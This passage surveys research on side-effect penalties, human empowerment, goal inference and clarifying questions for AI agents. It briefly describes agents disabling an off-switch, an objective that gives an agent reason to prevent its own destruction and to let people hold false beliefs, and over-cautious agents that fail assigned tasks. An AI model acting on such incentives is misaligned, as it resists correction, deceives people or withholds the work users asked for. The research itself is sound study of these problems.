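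An older approach penalised the agent only for being unable to return to the baseline state. That penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so the agent is penalised no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. In one gridworld (a small simulated room of squares), the agent had to move a box to reach its goal, and every available push was irreversible. Agents with the older penalty took the shortest path and pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. Agents with relative reachability took a longer path and left the box where they could still move it.

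Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derived a similar measure from an explicit story about the future. At each step the current task may end, with probability 1 − γ, and an unknown new task then begins in whatever state the agent has left behind. Each possible task i is to reach one particular state, and F(i) is its probability. On an ordinary step the agent receives an extra reward of

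β(1 − γ) × Σ F(i)Vᵢ*(s),

where Vᵢ*(s) is the expected value of γ to the power of the number of steps to that state. If all three tasks on the drive are equally likely, the sum is 0.93 with the files archived or in place and 0.33 with the files deleted. This is close to a special case of the delayed specification game, as Turner and colleagues point out, with "reach this state" as the only kind of objective.

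*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces states with reward functions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random numbers assigned to states. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted total of Rᵢ that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

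R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The denominator makes the penalty a share of what the agent could achieve by doing nothing, so a given λ has roughly the same effect in different environments.

Because AUP uses absolute values, it also penalises an agent for *gaining* abilities. Quasi-option value doesn't justify this. Turner and colleagues included gains because, if doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the off-switch increases what the agent can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

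### The choice of baseline

All three measures can make an agent interfere with other people if it compares its actions with the wrong alternative. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, many states can never be reached again. An agent that compares the present with the *starting state* is penalized for this, so it takes the dish off the belt. On the shared drive, such an agent would have a reason to stop a colleague from deleting their own files.

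The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent lets it pass. But if the task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off the belt, the vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt to remove the deviation.

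The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. If the agent rescues an object that would otherwise have been destroyed, it receives a penalty once and gains nothing by reversing the rescue. To catch delayed effects, the agent also has to simulate what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing.

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds. The agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a pacing person, disable its off-switch, return a rescued vase to the belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person. A pass means the agent did the best thing available.

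| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
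| AUP (stepwise baseline) | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The agents with penalties in this table planned with a perfect model of their world. A version of AUP that learned by trial and error, without simulating delayed effects, failed the off-switch test.

The stepwise baseline can also fail, because it can leave an agent with no incentive to prevent delayed harm from its own actions. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open a door to go to the shop, and wind from the open door will knock over a vase. The agent incurs a penalty for opening the door. After that, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it. Their 2020 paper therefore returned to a baseline that runs from the start of the task.

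Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo an effect of the agent's own actions. They differ because the user wanted the vase rescued and didn't want the door left open, and no baseline contains that information. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car seems harmless by comparison.

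In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues also defined interference formally. An extra reward creates an incentive to interfere if, when the agent has no task, some policy would earn more of that reward than the baseline policy. The plain future-task reward creates such an incentive. To remove it, they added an imaginary second agent that starts from the baseline state, and they rewarded the real agent for a future task only when both agents had reached its goal. The real agent then gains nothing by making a task possible that would have been impossible from the baseline state. They proved that this removes the incentive in deterministic environments, and it ended the interference in the sushi restaurant. The exact version also caused no side effects in the worlds where they could run it. A neural-network approximation was less reliable. With three boxes in the way, where the exact method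 ran out of memory, the approximation averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 with no extra reward.

The delayed specification game needs no baseline. Turner and colleagues rewrote its solution as a penalty relative to a do-nothing policy, but the do-nothing term is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot affect a decision. Whether the agent leaves the sushi alone depends on how much weight its prior gives to objectives that favor letting the customer eat, and a baseline substitutes for that part of the prior.

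### Testing AUP with goals revealed later

In their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues tested whether AUP helps an agent that learns its goal late. They compared an AUP agent with an ordinary agent trained only on the task reward, using 20-step episodes in the crate and pacing-person worlds. The *delayed specification score* is the value of a whole run, calculated as in the delayed specification game, when the agent receives the true goal at step 10. They scored both agents on 1,000 random goals, on the goal the designer intended (reach the target square without the side effect), and on the inverse of that goal.

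| AUP compared with the ordinary agent | Crate | Pacing person |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals on which AUP scored higher | 780 of 1,000 | 493 of 1,000 |
| Mean gain on random goals | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median gain on random goals | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Gain on the intended goal | 472 | 495 |
| Gain on the inverse goal | −2 | −20 |

On random goals, AUP clearly helped in the crate world. In the other world, it was no more likely to help than to hurt on a typical goal, and the small positive average gain came from a few large gains. Turner and colleagues do not know why the results differ between the two worlds. The random goals also came from the same distribution as AUP's auxiliary rewards, which should have favoured it.

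The gains on the intended goal are large because the side effect is permanent. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.996, losing 2 points per step forever adds up to 500 points. But they designed AUP to avoid exactly these side effects, so the inverse goal, under which the side effect is desirable, is a more informative test. Under that goal, the AUP agent loses only what it missed before step 10, because it can still cause the side effect afterwards. If only these two goals were possible, AUP would have the higher expected score in the pacing-person world whenever the probability of the intended goal exceeded about 4%.

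A variant of AUP without the absolute value signs produced the same behaviour in both worlds, so we can't tell from this test whether an agent should also be penalised for gaining abilities.

### Whose options count?

Like POWER, all three measures count only the agent's options and leave out everyone else's. They give the same numbers for an archive that only the agent can open as for an ordinary one, even though the user could no longer get at the files without the agent's help. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes this criticism of relative reachability and AUP.

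One way to measure a person's options is *empowerment*, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It is the largest possible mutual information between the person's actions and the state that follows, or how much their choices can determine what happens, measured in bits. If each action always has the same effect, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about. A user who can delete some files, archive them or leave them in place has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) trained assistants to increase a human's empowerment without inferring the human's goal, and tested the method with real users. The method can help when the goal is hard to infer, but it did not outperform an assistant that was told the goal.

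A count of options doesn't show which options they are. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent could replace the sushi on the belt with a vase, which then breaks, without changing empowerment. The agent has removed one reachable state and added another. They also expect an agent that maximises empowerment to interfere with events that would reduce it.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code. They cut human-style programs at random points, used a language model to estimate how predictable the continuation was, and trained the assistant to write the longest continuation whose estimated probability stayed above a threshold. The assistant learns to complete routine code and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. In a blinded study, 14 of 18 programmers preferred it to an ordinary model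 whose suggestions had a length limit. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other model's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it.

This is only indirect evidence for empowerment as an objective. The training rule uses predictability as a rough bound on empowerment and never counts the programmer's options. The preferred assistant also made suggestions about half as long, which may explain part of the result. Each participant used each assistant for 15 minutes on a programming puzzle, where rejecting a suggestion took almost no effort. Preferences formed in so short a time may also be a poor guide to people's later options. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale study of how people use AI assistants, found that optimising for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their empowerment in the long run.

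Increasing one person's options can reduce another's. A scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms gives its manager more flexibility but leaves fewer rooms for everyone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to maximise a user's empowerment in gridworlds with a bystander. The bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions. These worlds contain walls and movable boxes that make it easy to block someone, so the percentages don't predict how often this would happen in an office. The rate varied widely with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm.

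Heitzig and Potham propose an objective that covers everyone affected. For each person and each possible goal, the agent estimates C, the discounted probability that the person would attain the goal, given how people and the agent actually behave. The person's power is log₂ ΣC², where the sum is over goals. If the user can restore or delete the archived files in one step, the values of C are 1, 0.9 and 0.9, and the user has about 1.4 bits of power. If the files are gone, or the agent has locked them away and would refuse to restore them, the user has 0 bits.

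The formula that combines people's power gives extra weight to those who have least. At one setting, if four people have one bit of power each, no gain to three of them can make up for the fourth losing theirs. Heitzig and Potham also derive how often the agent should ask before acting on an order. If people press the wrong button 10% of the time and care nearly as much about later results as immediate ones, it should ask for one confirmation. But the same objective gives the agent a reason to prevent its own destruction, since people would permanently lose its help, and sometimes a reason to let people hold false beliefs about one another. Heitzig and Potham have analysed only simple theoretical cases so far.

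### Are random goals good enough?

Measures that treat all states alike can penalize a trivial loss more than a serious one. Suppose that nobody can recover a deleted file, and that every combination of files counts as one state. Each deletion then halves the number of reachable states. Under undiscounted relative reachability, the penalty is 0.5 for deleting the only copy of the raw data and 0.999 for deleting ten temporary files.

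Random rewards can instead make a large loss of options look small. If each combination has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, the best of N combinations is worth N/(N + 1) on average. For a patient agent that can pick the best combination and stay there, going from a million available combinations to half a million lowers its average reward by about one millionth of a point.

Turner and colleagues defend the use of random goals by arguing that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. Breaking a machine, for example, hinders every goal that depends on what it makes. In their gridworlds, five random rewards were enough to prevent the side effects, although none of the rewards described them. Turner also reports that AUP worked in larger environments derived from Conway's Game of Life, with little overhead. These results show that the measure can work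 when a harmful act affects many goals, but losing one dataset among thousands of files may affect very few.

The other reply is to choose better goals. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback which states or future tasks matter, and Turner and colleagues suggest using a few auxiliary goals related to the agent's work. Heitzig and Potham would let the agent weight possible goals by what it has learned about the person. On the shared drive, "someone can still reproduce last year's results" would be a far better auxiliary goal than any random one. Each proposal brings back part of the prior that the measures were meant to avoid, but a rough list of what people might need is easier to write than a full distribution over objectives.

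### How much caution is too much?

A penalty for closing off options also discourages the changes the user asked for. When λ is above 1 in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent never reaches its goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode and cuts off every auxiliary reward, so the penalty is λ and the reward is only 1. On the drive, a β above 1.5 had the same effect. The absolute version of the penalty makes this worse because it also penalizes the agent for gaining useful abilities.

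Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does its job. For the future-task reward, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest β at which the agent still completed the task. This approach works in a simulator, where a mistake does no harm. On a real drive, the first setting low enough for the agent to finish may also be low enough for it to delete the data. The approach also makes the agent as cautious as the task allows, even if the user is certain to want the files gone. The delayed specification game bases the weight on how soon an answer will come, but the agent must be able to estimate the wait.

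## How can the agent infer the goal from what the user says and does?

In the delayed specification game, the agent learns nothing about the goal until the user explains it in full. Real users reveal a good deal about it earlier without being asked, because what they type, open, move and delete depends on what they want.

Suppose the agent at the shared drive still has its initial beliefs, 0.75 for θ1 (free up space) and 0.25 for θ2 (the group needs the raw data), when it sees the user open the raw-data folder. Under its user model, the user does this with probability 0.2 if the objective is θ1 and 0.6 if it is θ2. Multiplying each belief by the matching probability gives 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so both objectives now have a probability of 0.5. With the payoffs in the original table, deleting everything is now worth 0 on average, keeping the files is worth 3, and deleting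 only the temporary ones is also worth 3.

The factor of three comes from the user model. A different designer might have assumed that people mostly open old folders to check them before throwing them away, and made the click three times as likely under θ1. The same click would then raise the probability of θ1 to 0.9, and the agent would value deletion at 8. If the agent has the wrong model, more evidence can make its error worse. Suppose the user opens the folder on three days, and the agent treats each day as independent evidence. The probability of θ2 is then 0.9 under the original model and about 0.01 under the alternative. If the original model is right, an agent using the alternative expects 9.8 from a deletion that is really worth −8.

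Choosing the user model that best predicts people's behaviour only partly protects against inferring the wrong goal. Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still lead to worse inferences about the goal. This can happen when the model is better at predicting actions whose meaning is already obvious but leads the agent to misinterpret ambiguous ones.

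### Instructions as evidence

Giving an instruction is also an action, so the agent can ask how likely a user with each objective would be to give it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied this idea to a very explicit kind of instruction, a reward function that an engineer writes for a robot. They assume that engineers choose a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the setting they have in mind. In symbols,

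P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the value, according to the true reward, of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in that setting. The number β measures how good the engineer is at choosing. Bayes' rule then turns the stated reward into a belief about the true one. The two need not come from the same set, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out, so a user who can only state simple rules may still have a complicated objective.

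Suppose the user of the shared drive could have written either "delete the old files" or "delete the old files except the raw data". If the drive held no raw data, both instructions would have had the same effect. The short one would then give no evidence about what the user wants done with raw data that arrives later, and the agent should keep its probability of θ1 at 0.75. Now suppose the raw data was already there and the user knew it. Assume that deleting everything is worth 10 under θ1 and −10 under θ2, and that following the instruction with the exception is worth 6 under both. With β at 0.1, the user would choose the short instruction with probability 0.60 under θ1 and 0.17 under θ2, so seeing it raises the agent's probability of θ1 to 0.91. The agent therefore needs to know what the user thought was on the drive when writing the instruction.

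Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot whose stated reward covered dirt, grass and a target. They then put it on maps where 5% of the cells were lava. The robot's behaviour on the original map would have been the same whatever weight the reward gave lava, so it remained uncertain about lava. It planned for the worst case among reward functions sampled from its belief, and entered lava much less often than a robot that took the stated reward literally. This worked even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into the three known types, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

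The robot avoided lava because it combined this belief with worst-case planning. If it had maximised expected reward, it would have planned with the average reward function and ignored its uncertainty. But worst-case planning would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The researchers generated the stated rewards themselves, so the experiment does not show whether real engineers make mistakes of the kind the formula assumes.

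*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several stated rewards, each for a different environment. It treats them as independent evidence about the true reward, so the agent can multiply their likelihoods. The independence assumption suits a user who writes a separate rule for each folder, but it suits a conversation less well because people usually consider their first instruction and the agent's response to it when they choose their second.

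### When the user is trying to teach the agent

The same action can mean something different when a user acts partly to teach the agent, as in the earlier paperclip example. In an example from Milli and Dragan, a robot watches a person walk and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a person who ignores the robot takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a *pedagogic* person, who wants to teach the robot, always takes the grass. If the person takes the pavement, a *literal* robot, which assumes the person is ignoring it, lowers the probability that grass is allowed from one half to one third. A *pragmatic* robot, which expects to be taught, lowers it to zero.

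*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a paper from July 2026, shows how a pragmatic interpretation can arise without any prior agreement. Take the earlier block-building example at the point where two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot have one block each left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot gives A a probability of 0.25. The reasoning has four steps:

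1. A human who ignores the robot places a block at the side if they want A, and is equally likely to choose the side or the top if they want B.
2. A robot that assumes this sees a block at the side and raises the probability of A to 0.4. B is still more likely, so the robot's best move is to complete B.
3. A human who foresees this also takes into account that the robot sometimes errs. Say each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1, and the robot's choices are moderately noisy. A human who wants B then expects 1.76 from the top and 1.20 from the side. One who wants A expects 0.80 from the side and −0.24 from the top.
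4. A robot that expects such a human takes a side block as proof of A and a top block as proof of B.

The paper proves that this single round of reasoning yields the best possible pair of policies for the whole game if the game is *action-separable*, meaning that the reasoning gives each objective signalling actions that no other objective shares, and that the human loses nothing by using them. The theorem applies in the limit where both players are perfectly rational. An accompanying algorithm checks the condition and finds the solution in time proportional to the number of objectives times the number of actions each player has.

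The tests are calculations for the two-shape task, without human participants. If A has prior probability b, a literal robot's belief in A after the human chooses a side block cannot exceed 2b/(1 + b), however rational the human is. The pragmatic robot's belief approaches 1 as the human becomes more rational. But the human's incentive to signal depends on the robot's imagined errors. When b is below one third and those errors become very rare, the human gains almost nothing by choosing the informative block, and the rationality needed for a clear signal grows exponentially.

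People may not reason this way. Suppose the human in the block task ignores the robot. A literal robot always completes B, which is right 75% of the time. A pragmatic robot is right whenever the human wants A, but it also builds A for the half of humans who want B but start at the side, so it is right only 62.5% of the time. If the human does teach, the pragmatic robot is always right and the literal one is still right 75% of the time. At this prior, the pragmatic interpretation is better only if more than a third of users teach.

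Milli and Dragan proved that in any game with a shared payoff, a literal robot paired with a teaching human does at least as well as a pragmatic robot paired with a human who ignores it. They also tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people, who moved through gridworlds where each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. Some knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that they would earn a bonus if the learner did well. The literal robot inferred the rewards more accurately than the pragmatic one in both groups, though the difference was not statistically significant for the people who were teaching. The literal model fitted about 30% of these teachers better than the pragmatic model did. In simulation, a mixture of teachers like this lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90%, which explains only part of its poor performance with real people.

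*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* argues that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, even when its model of them is inaccurate, while the literal robot builds B whatever they do. This argument is good when the user has time to learn how the assistant reacts, but weaker when the user is new and the action is irreversible, because one misread click could delete the data.

### How hard is it to learn what actions mean?

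People and assistants can also develop conventions over many interactions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied this in a repeated game. In each round, the human sees the current objective and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. In July 2026, they proved that no efficient learner can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies in every such game. The proof assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that RP ≠ NP, meaning that efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP.

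A remote control with three buttons illustrates why the problem is hard. The assistant has fifty routines, each of which satisfies some of the requests a user might have, and the best plan assigns the buttons to the three routines that together satisfy the most requests. Choosing those routines is the maximum coverage problem, and Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum is NP-hard. An efficient learner that exceeded this bound in every assistance game would also exceed it on maximum coverage.

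Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that reach the 63% share in the long run. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that share grows as T to the power 3/4, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. If the human and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the total grows only as the square root of T. Both rates ignore logarithmic factors.

The result rules out a better guarantee across all games, but an assistant can still do better in a particular one. The hard cases in the proof have fewer signals than objectives, so they cannot be action-separable. A user who can type can send far more signals than one with a remote control, and most of those signals already have a meaning. The 63% is relative to the best that the available signals allow, rather than to what an assistant that knows the goal could achieve. The model doesn't cover a long task with one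 hidden objective, such as clearing out the drive, where planning adds to the difficulty.

### Inferring a house from its first blocks

*AssistanceZero* studies a long task of this kind. A human builds a house in a simplified Minecraft world of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each block that either player places or removes correctly adds 1 to the score, and each mistake subtracts 1. Some help, such as digging out a foundation the human has outlined, requires little knowledge of the plan, but adding decorations requires a lot.

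The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy by trial and error. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network takes the history as input and produces four outputs: promising actions, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each block type in each cell of the finished house, and a prediction of what the human will do next. A tree search uses these outputs to simulate possible continuations and pick an action. The network is then trained on the search results and the outcomes of the episodes. Because it makes a separate prediction for each cell, it doesn't have to list the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

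When paired with a simulated human, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house, while the AssistanceZero assistant built 27%. With AssistanceZero's help, the human took 158 block actions instead of 200, and the pair completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% when the human worked alone. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the network had learned what the search found.

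The assistant uses the simulated human as its model of the user, and the researchers compared eight versions of this model. They based the imitation models on only 18 recorded building sessions by five people. The table shows three of the eight versions and the real participants.

| User model | Error in predicting people's actions (cross-entropy, lower is better) | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
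|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Assistants trained with near-optimal user models performed worst when paired with other user models, and those trained with user models that combined imitation and planning generally performed best. This is a reason to doubt the common assumption in assistance games that people act almost optimally for their goals.

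The researchers then had each of 16 people build the same house alone, with an AssistanceZero assistant trained with the combined model, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. On average, participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's 1.7 and the human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Its ability to learn from corrections impressed them. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them. But a wrong block is easy to remove, so guessing early is a good strategy in this game. On the shared drive, the correction might come after the only copy of the data is gone.

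### Goals that nobody can list in advance

Every house in this game is an arrangement of ten block types, but no grid can represent everything a user might want done with a drive. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) represents goals as sentences instead. Its *open-universe assistance game* replaces the fixed θ with a changing set of goals, and the reward is the number of active goals the agent has satisfied. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", refine this to "vanilla cake for 12" and then add "no dairy".

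Bayes' rule still applies in principle, but the agent needs some way to propose sentences that describe possible goals and to judge how well each fits the conversation. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma (2024) has a language model play a person with each candidate goal, and uses the resulting likelihoods to update the goals' probabilities. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) keep a small weighted set of candidate sentences. They ask a language model to rate how well each one fits instead of using the probabilities it assigns to text, which are often sensitive to typos and length.

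GOOD, a method by Ma and colleagues, ranks possible sets of goals in a tournament. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets and removes those that no longer fit. It then compares the remaining sets in pairs and judges which is more likely given the conversation. Each set's score is its number of wins divided by its total wins and losses, and the agent acts on sets whose scores are high and have little uncertainty. Two paraphrases of the same goal could both score 0.9, so the scores are not probabilities of competing objectives, and an agent could not simply multiply them by the payoffs in a table.

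Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidates included the correct answer, the tournament always put it first. Asking a model directly for the most likely candidate, or for probabilities for all of them, succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, the tournament's success rate fell to 33%, no better than answering without any candidates. This suggests that generating the right candidate is harder than recognising it, though the exact rates may not carry over to conversations about goals, because the questions came from a general dataset.

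In grocery shopping, household robot and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or exceeded the task scores of agents that worked from the full conversation or a summary of it, though it cost somewhat more to run. People can also read its list of goals to see why the agent acted as it did. However, language models played the users and gave most of the scores. An assistant that relies on a language model to judge what users mean may infer the goals of these simulated users more accurately than those of real people.

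## When should the agent ask instead of acting?

An agent that only watches the user can learn only from whatever evidence turns up. Asking a question lets it choose what to learn, but the user has to read and answer the question. In decision theory, the *value of information* is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns something before it chooses. This value doesn't account for the user's time and effort, so the agent has to subtract those. Ronald Howard set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* in 1966.

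### What is an answer worth?

In the original table for the shared drive, the agent's best choice without an answer is to delete everything, which has an expected value of 5. If the user's answer revealed the objective, the agent would delete the files under θ1, for a value of 10, and keep them under θ2, for a value of 6. The expected value would then be 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9, so a perfect answer is worth 4. The agent should ask if the question's burden on the user is less than 4 on the same scale.

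Suppose the answer is right only 80% of the time. The agent would delete everything if told "you can delete it" and keep everything if told "we need it". The first case adds 0.6 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 5.5 to the average and the second adds 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, for a total of 6.7. The answer is now worth 1.7. An answer that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, because even after "we need it" the probability of θ1 would be 0.71, and deletion would still be the best choice.

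The value of an answer also depends on the stakes. If the probability p of θ1 is above 0.6875, a perfect answer is worth 16 × (1 − p), where 16 is the difference under θ2 between the payoffs from keeping the files (6) and deleting them (−10). If asking lowers the payoff by 0.5, the agent should therefore ask unless p is above 0.97. Now suppose a backup raises the payoff from deleting the files under θ2 to 5. The difference shrinks to 1, and at the original p of 0.75 the answer is worth only 0.25, so the agent should no longer ask even though it is as uncertain as before.

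The value of information is never negative for an agent that chooses optimally, because it can always ignore the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this assuming that the agent has the same actions available after asking and that asking changes only what the agent knows. A slow reply can violate both assumptions, for instance if tonight's experiment fails for lack of space while the agent waits.

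### If the user can correct the agent afterwards

An agent that archives the files first can learn the objective from the user's correction. Suppose the user's effort reduces the reward by k for making a correction and by c for answering a question. If we ignore the reward lost before the correction, archiving first yields 9 − k and asking first yields 9 − c, so asking is worthwhile only when c is less than k.

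Archiving is a poor first move here because it is never exactly what the user wants, so the user always has to correct it. If the drive has a recycle bin, the agent could move everything there instead. This is right under θ1 and needs correcting only under θ2, so the expected cost of corrections falls to k/4. With k = 1, a question is worth asking only if it costs less than 0.25.

This assumes that the user always notices the mistake in time. Suppose one in ten users who need the data don't check the bin before it is permanently emptied. Acting first then loses 0.25 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 16) = 0.625 on average, so asking is better if the interruption is a smaller loss than that.

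### Why reducing uncertainty is a different aim

Many methods choose the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most. Uncertainty is usually measured as entropy, in bits, and the expected reduction is called *information gain*. With probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the agent has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether the group needs the raw data, so asking about it can gain at most 0.81 bits. The reward learner's earlier question about which old experiment mattered most to the user gains 3 bits if it has eight equally likely answers. An agent that maximises information gain will therefore ask the second question, even if no answer would change what it does.

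Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the value of information equals information gain when asking questions carries no penalty and the agent's only reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the user's true intent.

A simpler approach is to ask whenever uncertainty reaches a fixed threshold. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has a language model report two numbers at each step: its confidence in the next action, and its uncertainty about whether the request is complete. The agent asks when the second number reaches the threshold. Separating the two is useful because an agent can be unsure which of many similar shirts to buy even when the user has described the shirt fully, and asking may not help in that case.

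Matsnev tested this on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. The score, F1, combines the share of incomplete tasks that prompted a question with the share of questions that were about incomplete tasks. On the household tasks, the average F1 across five models was 73% higher than with a single confidence number, and 36% higher than with a version that also kept track of its earlier confidence. But a question about a missing detail counts fully toward F1 even if the detail makes no difference to the outcome. A fixed threshold is also the same for a drive with a backup as for one without, unless the model takes the stakes into account when it reports its uncertainty.

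### How REVOIR decides

In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues introduced REVOIR, a method that lets a language model estimate the value of a question without a table of payoffs. It works as follows:

1. The model updates the weighted set of statements described earlier, each a guess at what the user wants.
2. It drafts a response and scores it against each statement. The weighted average, minus the cost to the user of reading the response, is the immediate value of acting.
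3. It drafts several questions. For each question, it plays a user with each possible intent and writes that user's answer. It then updates the weights, drafts a new response and scores it. The average score, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, is the value of asking.
4. If the user will be able to correct the response, the model simulates corrections in the same way and adds their expected benefit to the value of acting.
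5. It asks the best question if asking has the higher value. Otherwise it acts.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the expected reward after the answer, which is 9 in the shared drive example, rather than the improvement of 4. The decision is the same either way, because they compare the 9, minus costs, with the 5 for acting immediately.

REVOIR uses a rough shortcut for the fourth step in its question-answering experiment. It sets the probability of a correction to one minus the largest weight, whatever the response is. For the shared drive that would be 0.25, which happens to be right if the agent moves the files to the recycle bin but is too low if it archives them. The shortcut also doesn't account for users who fail to notice a mistake.

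### Does it ask better questions?

The first experiment used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story filmed several times. One language model played the user, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. In one version the agent's answer ended the conversation, while in the other the user could correct the answer. The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. "ReAct" is an ordinary agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. REVOIR and its information-gain variant had the same word allowance, with the user able to read 300 words and write 150 per message without penalty.

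| Method | Questions, no corrections possible | Score | Questions plus corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Information-gain variant | 8.2 | 0.529 | 9.3 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.550 | 3.6 | 0.569 |
| Agent shown the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

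The scores are close, and REVOIR's main advantage is that it demands less of the user. Once corrections were possible, REVOIR used them and asked fewer questions, while every other method that asked questions needed more exchanges than before. At the smallest word budget, REVOIR's total exchanges rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, although it asked only half as many questions. At its best budget, the information-gain variant scored slightly higher than REVOIR on correctness, at 0.577, with 6.9 questions and corrections.

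Nine people checked the simulation by reading logged conversations, and they agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Several of those 10 looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. So real users may let more mistakes through than the simulated ones did, which would make acting first less attractive than the experiment suggests.

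The second experiment used ADAPT, a text simulation in which an agent makes breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, and the table gives results for people whose preferences the agents had not seen.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| STaR-GATE (fine-tuned) | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
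| Reflection-DPO (fine-tuned) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
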